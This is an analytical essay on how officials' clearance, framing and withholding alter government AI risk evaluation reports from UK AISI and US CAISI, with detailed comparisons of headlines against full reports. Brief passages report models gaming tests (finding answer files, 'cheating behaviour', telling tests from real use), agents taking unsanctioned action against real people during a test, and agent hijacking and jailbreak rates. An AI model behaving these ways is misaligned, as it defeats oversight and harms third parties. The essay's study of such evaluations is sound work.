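# How political sign-off changes the technical content of AI risk evaluation reports

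## What an AI risk evaluation reports, and where officials can change it

Governments test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do much of this work. CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Technical staff run the tests and write up the results. An official may then have to approve the text, a step called sign-off, before the agency can publish it. Within a single government, sign-off usually takes the form of clearance, in which a draft passes up from technical managers to political appointees. Governments also sign off on some international scientific reports, most famously those of the Intergovernmental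 Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries they approve line by line.

Officials who approve a report can change how large a risk looks without changing the data. Turning a test score into a statement about danger takes several steps, and at each step somebody chooses what to count, what to compare it with and which words to use.

### From a test score to a judgement of risk

Suppose a government institute has tested a new model on hacking. The finding below is invented, as is every figure in it.

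> The model completed 38 of 100 hacking tasks (95% interval 29% to 48%). A typical task takes a professional about three hours. The best model on the market completed 61 tasks, and an older model that anyone can download completed 22. The score is a lower bound, because success rates were still rising when attempts reached their computing limit. The target systems had no active defenders. The model would probably give real help to a modestly skilled attacker against poorly protected networks.

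The meaning of the 38 depends first on the tasks and on how the testers score them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of a Chinese model on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the benchmark, which gives credit for milestones on the way to a working attack. It reached the most serious milestone, running any code it likes on the target, in 0 of 41 cases, so "32%" and "none" are both accurate accounts of the same test. The most capable models reached that milestone in 20 of 41 cases on average.

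The 95% interval in the invented result means that if the institute drew many sets of 100 similar tasks and computed an interval from each in the same way, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true success rate on tasks of that kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls this rate generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from accuracy on a benchmark's fixed list of questions. Intervals for the fixed list are narrower because they leave out the uncertainty from which questions were chosen, and two models can differ reliably on the list without differing reliably on the wider population of questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on another downloadable Chinese model, lists scores with one standard error on either side. Written that way, the invented result becomes 38 ± 5, which looks twice as precise as "29% to 48%" even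 though the data are the same.

A success rate means little to most readers without a comparison. One comparison is the time a human expert would need for the same task. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Another is the performance of other models. A third, the uplift study, measures how much better people do with the model than with an alternative such as an internet search. CAISI is still working out how to run uplift studies, and NIST is taking comments on a draft guide until February 2027.

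The lower-bound caveat comes from capability elicitation, the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that its developer had supplied. AISI concluded that tests run on too small a computing budget underestimate the difficulty of the tasks a model can handle. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. Tests can also overstate ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from ten governments' testing bodies, warns that testers who tune their prompts on the same questions they later report can misestimate ability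 by overfitting. Scores obtained that way will tend to be too high, so it would be wrong to label them lower bounds.

The last sentence of the invented finding is the judgement of risk, which is the least standardised part. The network's guide covers objectives, prompts, sampling and error bars at length but expressly leaves out the interpretation of results. Going from "38 of 100" to "real help to a modestly skilled attacker" requires assumptions about who the attackers are, what they lack and how well their targets defend themselves. Reasonable experts will disagree about all of these assumptions, so an official has more room to argue for a different judgement than for a different number.

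### Confidence and likelihood

Climate science has the best-developed vocabulary for separating two kinds of uncertainty in such a judgement, likelihood and confidence, which everyday English blurs. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines likelihood as the probability of an outcome and ties words to ranges: "very likely" means 90 to 100%, "likely" 66 to 100%, and "unlikely" 0 to 33%. Confidence is the degree of trust in a finding, given the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how well experts agree. It has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", with no percentages attached, and is unrelated to the "confidence" in a statistical confidence interval. Words with fixed meanings like these are called calibrated language.

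The invented finding shows how likelihood and confidence can differ. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, 38 successes in 100 put the chance that the true rate exceeds 30% at about 96%, so "very likely" is the right term. But the only evidence on whether the model could break into an actual company is one set of tasks, from one laboratory, on undefended targets, so an author might reasonably report low or medium confidence. An approver could change "medium" to "low" without changing any probability in the text.

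Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes criticism that the distinctions between the IPCC's uncertainty scales remain unclear. AI evaluations often have no such scale. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) at its release, but did not define "probably". If a reviewer changed the word to "possibly", nobody outside could tell how much the meaning had changed.

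### What an edit does to the finding

A softening edit makes a risk seem smaller or less certain than it did in the draft, and a hardening edit makes it seem larger or more certain. Coarsening replaces a number or range with a vaguer expression, without clearly softening or hardening the finding. Withholding means delaying, classifying or never publishing a finished finding.

| Change to the invented draft | What the reader is left with | Type |
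|---|---|---|
| "38 of 100" becomes "moderate" | No figure to set against other models or later tests | Coarsening |
| The interval goes | A bare 38%, which looks exact | Usually hardening |
| "Lower bound" goes | 38% as the model's full ability | Softening |
| "No active defenders" goes | 38% as if against real networks | Hardening |
| The older model goes, the best one stays | A model well behind the leader | Softening |
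| The finding moves to an annex | Nothing, for those who read only the summary | Softening |
| The agency holds the report back | Nothing, or nothing in time | Withholding |

Some of these labels depend on the reader's situation. Deleting the interval counts as hardening because it makes the finding look more certain. But if the government treats 45% as a warning level, the same deletion softens the finding for a reader who is checking against that level. A bare 38% is safely below it, while an interval reaching 48% shows that the test cannot rule out a model above it.

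"Moderate" is misleading in a different way. One reader will picture 20% and another 60%, so the edit can make the result look either lower or higher than it was. If next year's model scores 55 and is also called "moderate", the public record won't show the 17-point rise. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to keep findings general enough to reflect the evidence but not so general that they lose their substance. By that standard, a vague word is right where the evidence is vague, but a count of 38 out of 100 is exact and should be reported as a number.

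Removing a caveat can make a risk sound smaller or greater, depending on the caveat. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, on a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, has caveats of both kinds. The model finished the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and its performance was still improving at the computing limit, so the result may understate what it can do. Removing that caveat would make the risk sound smaller. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result may overstate the danger to a well-run company, and leaving this out would make the risk sound greater. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a test built around industrial control systems. AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the exercise, so the failure did not necessarily show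 weakness against industrial equipment. Removing that explanation would make the result seem more reassuring than it is.

Changing the comparison model can reverse a reader's impression of a result while every figure stays true. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average. The most capable US models reached 28.5, and GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, reached 11. These figures fit both "well behind the frontier" and "the strongest hacking model anyone can download". The published assessment gives both comparisons, starting with the gap to the frontier. There is not always a single correct comparison model to defend against such a change. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on one kind of hacking test and about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on another, so the estimate of how far it trails the leaders differs by about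 three months depending on the test.

Framing can also change how readers judge a result, even if nothing is deleted. The invented model's score can be reported as 38 of 100 tasks passed or 62 failed. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people take a 10% chance of dying more seriously than a 90% chance of surviving, and they suggest reporting both.

Moving material to an annex is the hardest of these edits to judge from outside, because technical reports routinely put detail at the back. CAISI's table of GLM-5.2 scores, for example, is on page 15 of 21, and the bullet points of the executive summary contain no benchmark score, which is ordinary drafting. Moving a finding softens the report when that finding would have changed a summary reader's view of the risk.

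### Four powers an official may hold

Which of these edits an official can make depends on the official's powers. The weakest is the power to comment. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, but the panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had "full discretion" over the content. A panel member could have urged the writers to use "moderate" in the invented finding, but the writers could have declined.

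An official with the power to edit can change the text directly. Rules often try to limit such edits to style. The Department of Commerce's *Public Communications* (2008), the order governing how NIST and the department's other agencies release information, allows press officers to help present scientific findings but not to alter their substance "in any way". But presentation and substance are hard to tell apart. A press officer could sincerely regard "moderate" as a plainer way of putting "38 of 100", and the interval as clutter.

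The same order gives the head of the agency, or a delegate, a veto over publication by requiring their approval before written research is released. They may not refuse approval because of the research's policy, budget or management implications. In 2007 the NWSEO, the union of National Weather Service staff, objected that this limit was vague in an earlier version of the order, and that the text set no standard for approving or rejecting a paper. The 2008 order kept the limit in nearly the same words. The protection covers only what the order defines as a "Fundamental Research Communication", which may not contain proprietary or classified material and loses its status if it also discusses policy. An evaluation that relied on confidential access to a company's model, or that ended with advice to government, could fall outside it. The employee's immediate supervisor decides which category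 applies. Staff have 45 days to appeal against a refusal, or against changes that affect scientific accuracy, and should get a ruling within two business days.

An official who can veto a report can also influence its content without using the veto. The official can ask for changes as a condition of approval, and authors who expect an objection may make the changes beforehand. Changes made beforehand leave no marked-up draft, because the softer wording is already in the first version the official sees.

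Control of timing may be the power that matters most in AI, even though it seems the mildest, because findings go out of date quickly. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before its developer's target date for releasing the weights, the files that let anyone run the model. A one-week delay would have left the text unchanged but made the results too late to inform that release. The Commerce order asks for approval of official material "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline, although it caps the review of employees' private writing at fourteen days. Outsiders may be unable to tell that a report was delayed. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report has 8 July on its cover but quotes a market value as of 17 July, so unless one of the dates is a mistake, the text was still changing after its official date. The halt to CAISI reports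 in 2026 applied to whole reports, not their wording.

The effect of an official's power depends on when the official uses it as well as how strong it is. The network's guide recommends preregistration, in which testers get approval for their experiments and the draft form of their report before they begin work on the model. An official who signs off at that point does not yet know the results.

### Why officials have good reason to review

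Officials have legitimate reasons to review reports before publication. A hacking evaluation can contain working attack methods, and publishing the test questions lets developers train on them, which spoils the test for later models. Companies give testers access on confidential terms, and for CAISI's capability tests of US models this included versions with some safeguards switched off. President Trump's order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025) tells agencies to publish influential data and analyses and to communicate the degree of uncertainty, but it exempts national security and confidential business information from publication. For work that pertains to national security, the agency head alone decides how far the order's requirements apply. Evaluations of hacking and biological weapons are obvious candidates for exemption, so the duty to report uncertainty may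 be weakest for the findings with the highest stakes.

Reviewers also catch mistakes. A configuration error may degrade a model's performance and make its score too low, or the model may find an answer file that the testers left in the system, which makes its score too high. Reviewers can also make a report clearer. CAISI plots overall ability on a scale where 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, and a non-specialist editor helps readers by asking for a plain sentence beside the chart.

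An edit alone therefore proves little. Suppose that, during clearance, the invented finding drops from 38 of 100 to 36, with an interval of 27% to 46%. By definition this is a softening. If a reviewer discovered that the model had copied two answers from a file, it is also a correction, and keeping the 38 would have distorted the result. The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), an order that covers political appointees as well as scientists, makes a similar distinction. Omitting results counts as falsification when the research record no longer represents the research accurately, but honest error and differences of opinion do not count as misconduct. A reader with only the two versions of the text would need the test logs, or the reviewer's stated reason for the change, to tell a correction from political pressure.

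## Published government evaluations of AI models: headlines compared with the full reports

The public usually gets only one version of an AI evaluation, along with a press release or a short summary. Comparing the summary with the full report shows which numbers the government put in front of most readers and which limitations it placed deeper in the report. It doesn't show who made those choices, because technical staff, a press officer or a minister's aide could have written the summary. Whoever wrote it may also have worked from a report that had already been changed during clearance.

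### DeepSeek, September 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to test leading Chinese systems. In the press release, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In a separate post, which Tom's Hardware reproduced, he wrote that letting adversaries control AI "poses serious risks to our security".

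The findings listed below that statement are more limited. CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with four US ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on "almost every" benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the US model solved "over 20% more tasks", which could mean 20 percentage points or a fifth more. If DeepSeek's model solved 40 of 100 tasks, the US model solved more than 60 on the first reading and more than 48 on the second. The release doesn't give margins for the other subjects, uncertainty intervals or task counts, so readers can't use it to determine how large a gap "far behind" describes.

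The release's heading on price is broader than the finding beneath it. According to the heading, DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the finding covers only one US model, which cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini. The release gives no prices for the other three US models.

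In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent works for the attacker. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow such instructions. NIST's release gives only this ratio, which would be the same for 12% against 1% as for 96% against 8%. NIST published both rates for jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's refusals. The DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the US reference models answered 8%. CAISI used DeepSeek's most secure model in both comparisons, so it did not widen the gap by choosing a weaker one.

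According to the release, DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates from the full report as 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek, against 2 to 3% for US models. "Four times" therefore fits the Chinese answers, while the difference in English was two or three percentage points. When CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, it published the rates by language (about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English) and warned that they were not directly comparable with the DeepSeek scores because the question set was larger.

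The full DeepSeek report also included disclaimers, quoted by MeriTalk, that the evaluation was preliminary and did not endorse any model. The press release omits both, which makes the warning about using DeepSeek's models sound stronger. But the phrase "trailing far behind" makes a different risk seem smaller, that criminals could download a capable Chinese model and use it for hacking. An official who wants to advertise an American lead and also discourage Chinese imports has a reason to overstate the first risk and understate the second.

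Politicians took up the findings within days. Axios quoted Republican Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

### What critics said, and what CAISI could answer

The most extensive outside criticism of the evaluation is Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which calls it a political "hit piece". Hartford develops "uncensored" AI models, which gives him a stake in how governments talk about weak safeguards, but several of his objections can be checked.

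Hartford complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama or Mistral, and so could not tell whether weak safeguards were specific to DeepSeek or common to open models. This is partly wrong, because CAISI included gpt-oss, an open-weight model. But the press release gives no separate security result for gpt-oss, which Hartford considers very easy to jailbreak, so his objection still applies to the headline. He also noted that CAISI had not tested US models for American bias. The release mentions only a test for Chinese government narratives, which will find national bias mainly in Chinese models.

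Hartford's complaint about private benchmarks is weaker. Outsiders can't reproduce these tests and have to trust CAISI's scores. But keeping the questions private also prevents developers from training on them, and CAISI used public benchmarks as well.

Hartford also objects that CAISI blurred two ways of using DeepSeek. People who use the company's own app send their data to servers in China, while people who download a model and run it themselves send nothing. The release counts downloads as evidence of growing adoption and warns of risks to national security without drawing this distinction. But the hijacking and jailbreaking results don't depend on it, because a model that obeys planted instructions will do so on any computer. Hartford himself lists susceptibility to jailbreaks as a legitimate concern. Much of his essay rebuts the idea that the models contain spyware, which the press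 release does not allege.

These criticisms weaken the framing more than the measurements. Even if the "12 times" figure rests on a small base, the gap between jailbreak rates of 94% and 8% is too large for a missing confidence interval to matter much, unless CAISI tested only a handful of requests.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's next flagship model, V4 Pro, as a single web page with no statement from an official. CAISI (2026) put the model "about 8 months" behind the frontier because it performed much like GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The estimated lag is therefore about four times as long on CAISI's benchmarks as on DeepSeek's.

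The eight-month figure has no confidence interval, but the overall scores behind it have 95% intervals: 800 ± 28 for V4 Pro, 999 ± 27 for Opus 4.6 and 1260 ± 28 for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the table. On CAISI's scale, the 199-point gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 means that Opus 4.6 has about three times the odds of solving a task. The score table does not include GPT-5, the model that the headline comparison relies on.

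The individual scores came without margins in May. In July CAISI published standard errors for most of them in its GLM-5.2 report.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Standard error (July) | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32%, estimated from a subset | None given | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 5.4 | 60% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 2.8 | 79% |
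| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | Not in the July table | 63% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 2.1 | 91% |
| Expert science problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 3.1 | 72% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 1.2 | 92% |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 1.3 | 95% |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96% | 1.3 | 94% |

V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, although its lead on FrontierScience is smaller than the standard error. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on three others. CAISI imputed one of those three scores, the hacking result, from a sample of the tasks. CAISI also weighted its five subject areas equally, so the three mathematics tests together count only as much as the single abstract reasoning test in the table. Other reasonable weights would produce a different number of months.

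CAISI had good reasons for its choices. The mathematics scores are so close to 100% that they barely separate the models, and two of the tests on which V4 Pro did badly use questions that CAISI described as held-out and uncontaminated. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, which stops anyone, including an official, from dropping a test after seeing the result. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one of the science tests to check its setup.

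An advance commitment of this kind does not determine which results reach the headline. CAISI listed among its key findings that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable US model on 5 of 7 benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. This is evidence against a simple story of political slant. CAISI says it chose GPT-5.4 mini for the comparison because it was the only US model that was neither significantly worse on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token. It also gives technical reasons for leaving two benchmarks out of the cost comparison. The September 2025 press release, by contrast, gave a single percentage and had a plural heading.

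### GLM-5.2, July 2026

CAISI's (2026) web summary of its GLM-5.2 assessment repeats the report's executive summary almost word for word. It keeps "probably" in the claim that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model, calls the results on safeguards and security "mixed", and includes no statement from an official. The executive summary, however, differs from the rest of the 21-page report.

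In the body of its evaluation, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed US models. On ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2. The summary's bullet points compare GLM-5.2 only with older US models that it matched, though a chart beside them plots the leading ones. The department had advertised American dominance the year before, but it left the sentence most flattering to US models out of the summary. In this report's terms, the omission is a hardening because it makes the Chinese model look closer to the frontier.

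The summary also omits details about safeguards that favour GLM-5.2. According to one bullet point, the safeguards allow help with "agentic cyber exploit development", meaning that the model will work through many steps to build an attack. That finding comes from 10 tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 refused. It refused most of a separate set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. According to another bullet point, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models. In the body of the report, CAISI adds that GLM-5.2 answered fewer of these questions than the other Chinese models it tested. The biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct, so a detailed wrong answer would look as worrying as a correct one.

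The safeguards comparison also depends on the setup. CAISI ran the US models with their developers' filters and GLM-5.2 without any, because people who host GLM-5.2 themselves would have none. This is a sensible way to compare the products as people use them, but it does not show how readily each model refuses without filters.

The summary's wording was suitably weak where the evidence was thin. According to the summary, GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" against hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. None of the public attack methods CAISI tried succeeded, but the harder test, in which software searches for new attacks, covered one malicious task and one route of attack over five runs.

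Comparing a report's summary with its body cannot reveal a subject that is missing from both. The 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking included results on Chinese government narratives, but the V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 evaluations have none. In an August 2026 letter to the Department of Commerce, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained that CAISI no longer published such results. CAISI may have dropped the tests, or it may have run them and not published the results. The texts fit both explanations equally well. There was also the order to stop publishing reports altogether.

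### AISI's headlines

British headlines also omit details, some of which would make the results look stronger and others weaker. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* opened by reporting that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. It compared this with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

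The headline's lower figure, four months, is GLM-5.2's lag behind the frontier on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. V4 Pro lagged by five months on the same tasks. The upper figure, seven months, is GLM-5.2's lag in simulated attacks on whole networks, which UK AISI called weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations. In the main simulation, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out. V4 Pro's lag there must therefore exceed seven months, which is outside the headline range. The headline includes GLM-5.2's network result but omits V4 Pro's, which makes the open models look closer to the frontier than the full results do.

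Other details later in the report point the opposite way. AISI thought its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do, because it had not tuned its methods to them. The earlier gap of 6 to 10 months comes from internal tests, so outsiders cannot check the trend.

AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, AISI on its short tasks and CAISI on its combined score. The US Department of Commerce does not clear AISI's reports, so the agreement is some evidence that its clearance of CAISI's report did not change this finding. The evidence is limited because the two institutes work closely together and may share methods and assumptions.

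UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. Its first bullet point and the two beneath it all contain the phrase "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". Much further down, they reported that Kimi K3 had completed an entire 32-step network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 and 7 of 10 for the best closed models. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if given a way in. Leaving this out of the opening makes the risk seem smaller, because for a company with poor defences, it is more useful to know that a model that will soon be downloadable can finish the attack at all than to know the average number of steps it completes. On its own website, AISI shortened the finding further, writing that Kimi K3 "trails leading US frontier closed weight models on cyber capability".

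The joint page makes clear how little testing lay behind it. Its title and first bullet point include the word "preliminary", and the body explains that Kimi K3's overall hacking score has a wider interval because it is based only on ExploitBench. Two days earlier, AISI had reported finding "cheating behaviour" in all of its hacking evaluations. The Kimi K3 page does not say whether anyone checked the successful run for it, an omission that the headline did not cause.

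In December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of testing. The UK government's announcement said that safeguards were improving and that "huge strides are being made". The same sentence began with a "while" clause acknowledging that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, used the report to advertise the government's diligence, much as Lutnick had used an evaluation to advertise a national lead. Narayan told the press that the report "shows how seriously the UK takes the responsible development of AI", Computer Weekly reported.

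### Who decides what AISI publishes

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, UK AISI says it aims to publish "a select portion" of its evaluation results and restricts proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. Elsewhere, AISI has written that it never endorses a model as safe.

These statements set out grounds for withholding but do not identify who applies them. It could be AISI's director, a minister, the security services or, under an access agreement, the company that supplied the model. A factsheet on the *Trends Report* explains why "the government is publishing this report", so the UK government regards itself as the publisher. That would be consistent with a system of ministerial approval but doesn't show that one exists.

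Whoever approves AISI's publications has let embarrassing material through. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine hacking tests. An approver who wanted only to protect the institute's reputation would have had good reason to object.

### No draft to compare

Neither CAISI's list of publications nor AISI's includes a draft of a model evaluation alongside the version that officials cleared. NIST publishes drafts of its guidance, such as its guide to uplift studies, but has not done the same for test results.

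The closest substitute for a pre-clearance draft is a page that changed after publication. NIST updated the 2025 DeepSeek press release seven weeks after issuing it, the V4 Pro page after one day and the Kimi K3 page after nearly three weeks. None of the three has a note of what changed. Archived copies might reveal the edits, but both versions would have passed clearance, so comparing them would not show what clearance changed.

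Even when a published number visibly changes, readers may be unable to tell why. CAISI's report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. In the Kimi K3 assessment, published six days after the GLM-5.2 summary, UK AISI and CAISI gave the same model 24% on the same benchmark. The difference is nearly three standard errors. A repeat run or a change of settings could easily account for it, but the later page doesn't explain the change.

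The main limit on the AI evidence is that no draft is available to compare with its final version. The GLM-5.2 summary closely matches its report, which could mean that officials changed nothing or that they changed both texts before anyone outside saw them. Without a draft and final version to compare, nobody can count how often clearance has softened or hardened a finding about AI, or show from the published texts that it has ever done so.

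## US evaluation results withheld from the public, 2025 to 2026

When an official withholds a report, outsiders have no edited text to examine, so their evidence has to come from a gap between the report's date and its release, a leak, or a refusal to hand over documents. In the United States, the evidence on AI testing begins in the last months of the Biden administration.

### Results that waited in 2025

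In October 2024 NIST helped run a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia. Researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave and exposed weaknesses in NIST's own guidance on testing, according to *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*, which Wired published in August 2025. NIST wrote a report on the exercise but did not release it. Wired's anonymous sources said it was one of several AI documents that NIST withheld for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, people at NIST guessed what their next superiors would dislike, so nobody in the new administration had to forbid publication or put a refusal in writing.

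Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* gives a first-hand account of the other case from 2025. In it, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that government testers examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results then stayed inside the government "for months while Commerce Department leadership proved indecisive". CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September, after the company had released newer models. The former official campaigns for faster testing and publication, which may color the account. But the account blames indecision rather than an attempt to hide bad news, and indecision alone can delay a report until it is no longer useful.

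### Executive Order 14409 and the instruction to stop publishing

In early May 2026, CAISI's role seemed to be growing. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, some of them before release. Chris Fall, CAISI's new director, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential.

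On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, NSA) and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the hacking abilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Commerce, which contains NIST and CAISI, has a say in designing the process but is not listed among those consulted about the decision.

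The rest of the scheme is voluntary. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, on terms that include nondisclosure. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and it does not mention CAISI. It neither requires nor forbids publication, and provides only for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It covers only hacking, so its text would not justify withholding results on biological weapons or political censorship.

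A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, a summary of the Journal's story, instead calls this a pause while the government carries out the order, a difference that became important within weeks. The Journal relied on unnamed sources but named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

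The White House neither confirmed nor denied the story. A spokeswoman told the Journal that implementing the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Hsiao (2026) repeated the account a day later in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, but attributed it to another outlet's "multiple people familiar with the matter", so the article adds no independent source. The instruction itself has never become public.

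Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June, asking the administration to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that outside researchers build on public results, and that CAISI's findings about DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also accepted much of the security argument, praising the NSA's expertise and warning that adversaries might steal American technology.

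Budd's evidence for the halt was the Journal's story, so his letter does not corroborate it. He also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments. The order lets the director decide which models are covered, but it does not specify who decides what "as appropriate" means. Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, who is nominally in charge of CAISI, only received a copy.

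### What CAISI published after the halt

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July. Another assessment followed within days. Whatever officials told CAISI in June therefore did not prevent it from publishing a new assessment of a Chinese model less than six weeks later.

| Release date | Model assessed | Timing |
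|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Before the reported halt |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Before the reported halt |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Before the reported halt |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 38 days after the Journal's story |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, jointly with UK AISI | 44 days after the Journal's story |

NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. If there was a complete halt, it was short. Eleven weeks passed between the V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 assessments, compared with twenty weeks between those of Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro, so without the leak, a regular visitor to NIST's website would not have noticed a halt.

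The latest standalone test of a US model on NIST's list dates from the Biden years, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Since then, CAISI has published scores for US models mainly as comparisons in reports on Chinese ones. There was therefore no public series of US reports for officials to stop, and the release of reports on Chinese models does not show that officials blocked reports on US ones. CAISI continued to publish these comparisons after June. Its GLM-5.2 report names Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and gives their scores on nine benchmarks. Six days later, in the written findings on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI referred only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". One such difference between two reports is not enough evidence to infer a policy.

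The halt may have affected reports that CAISI was preparing under its agreements with US companies. Nobody outside the government knows whether CAISI had planned to publish any of them.

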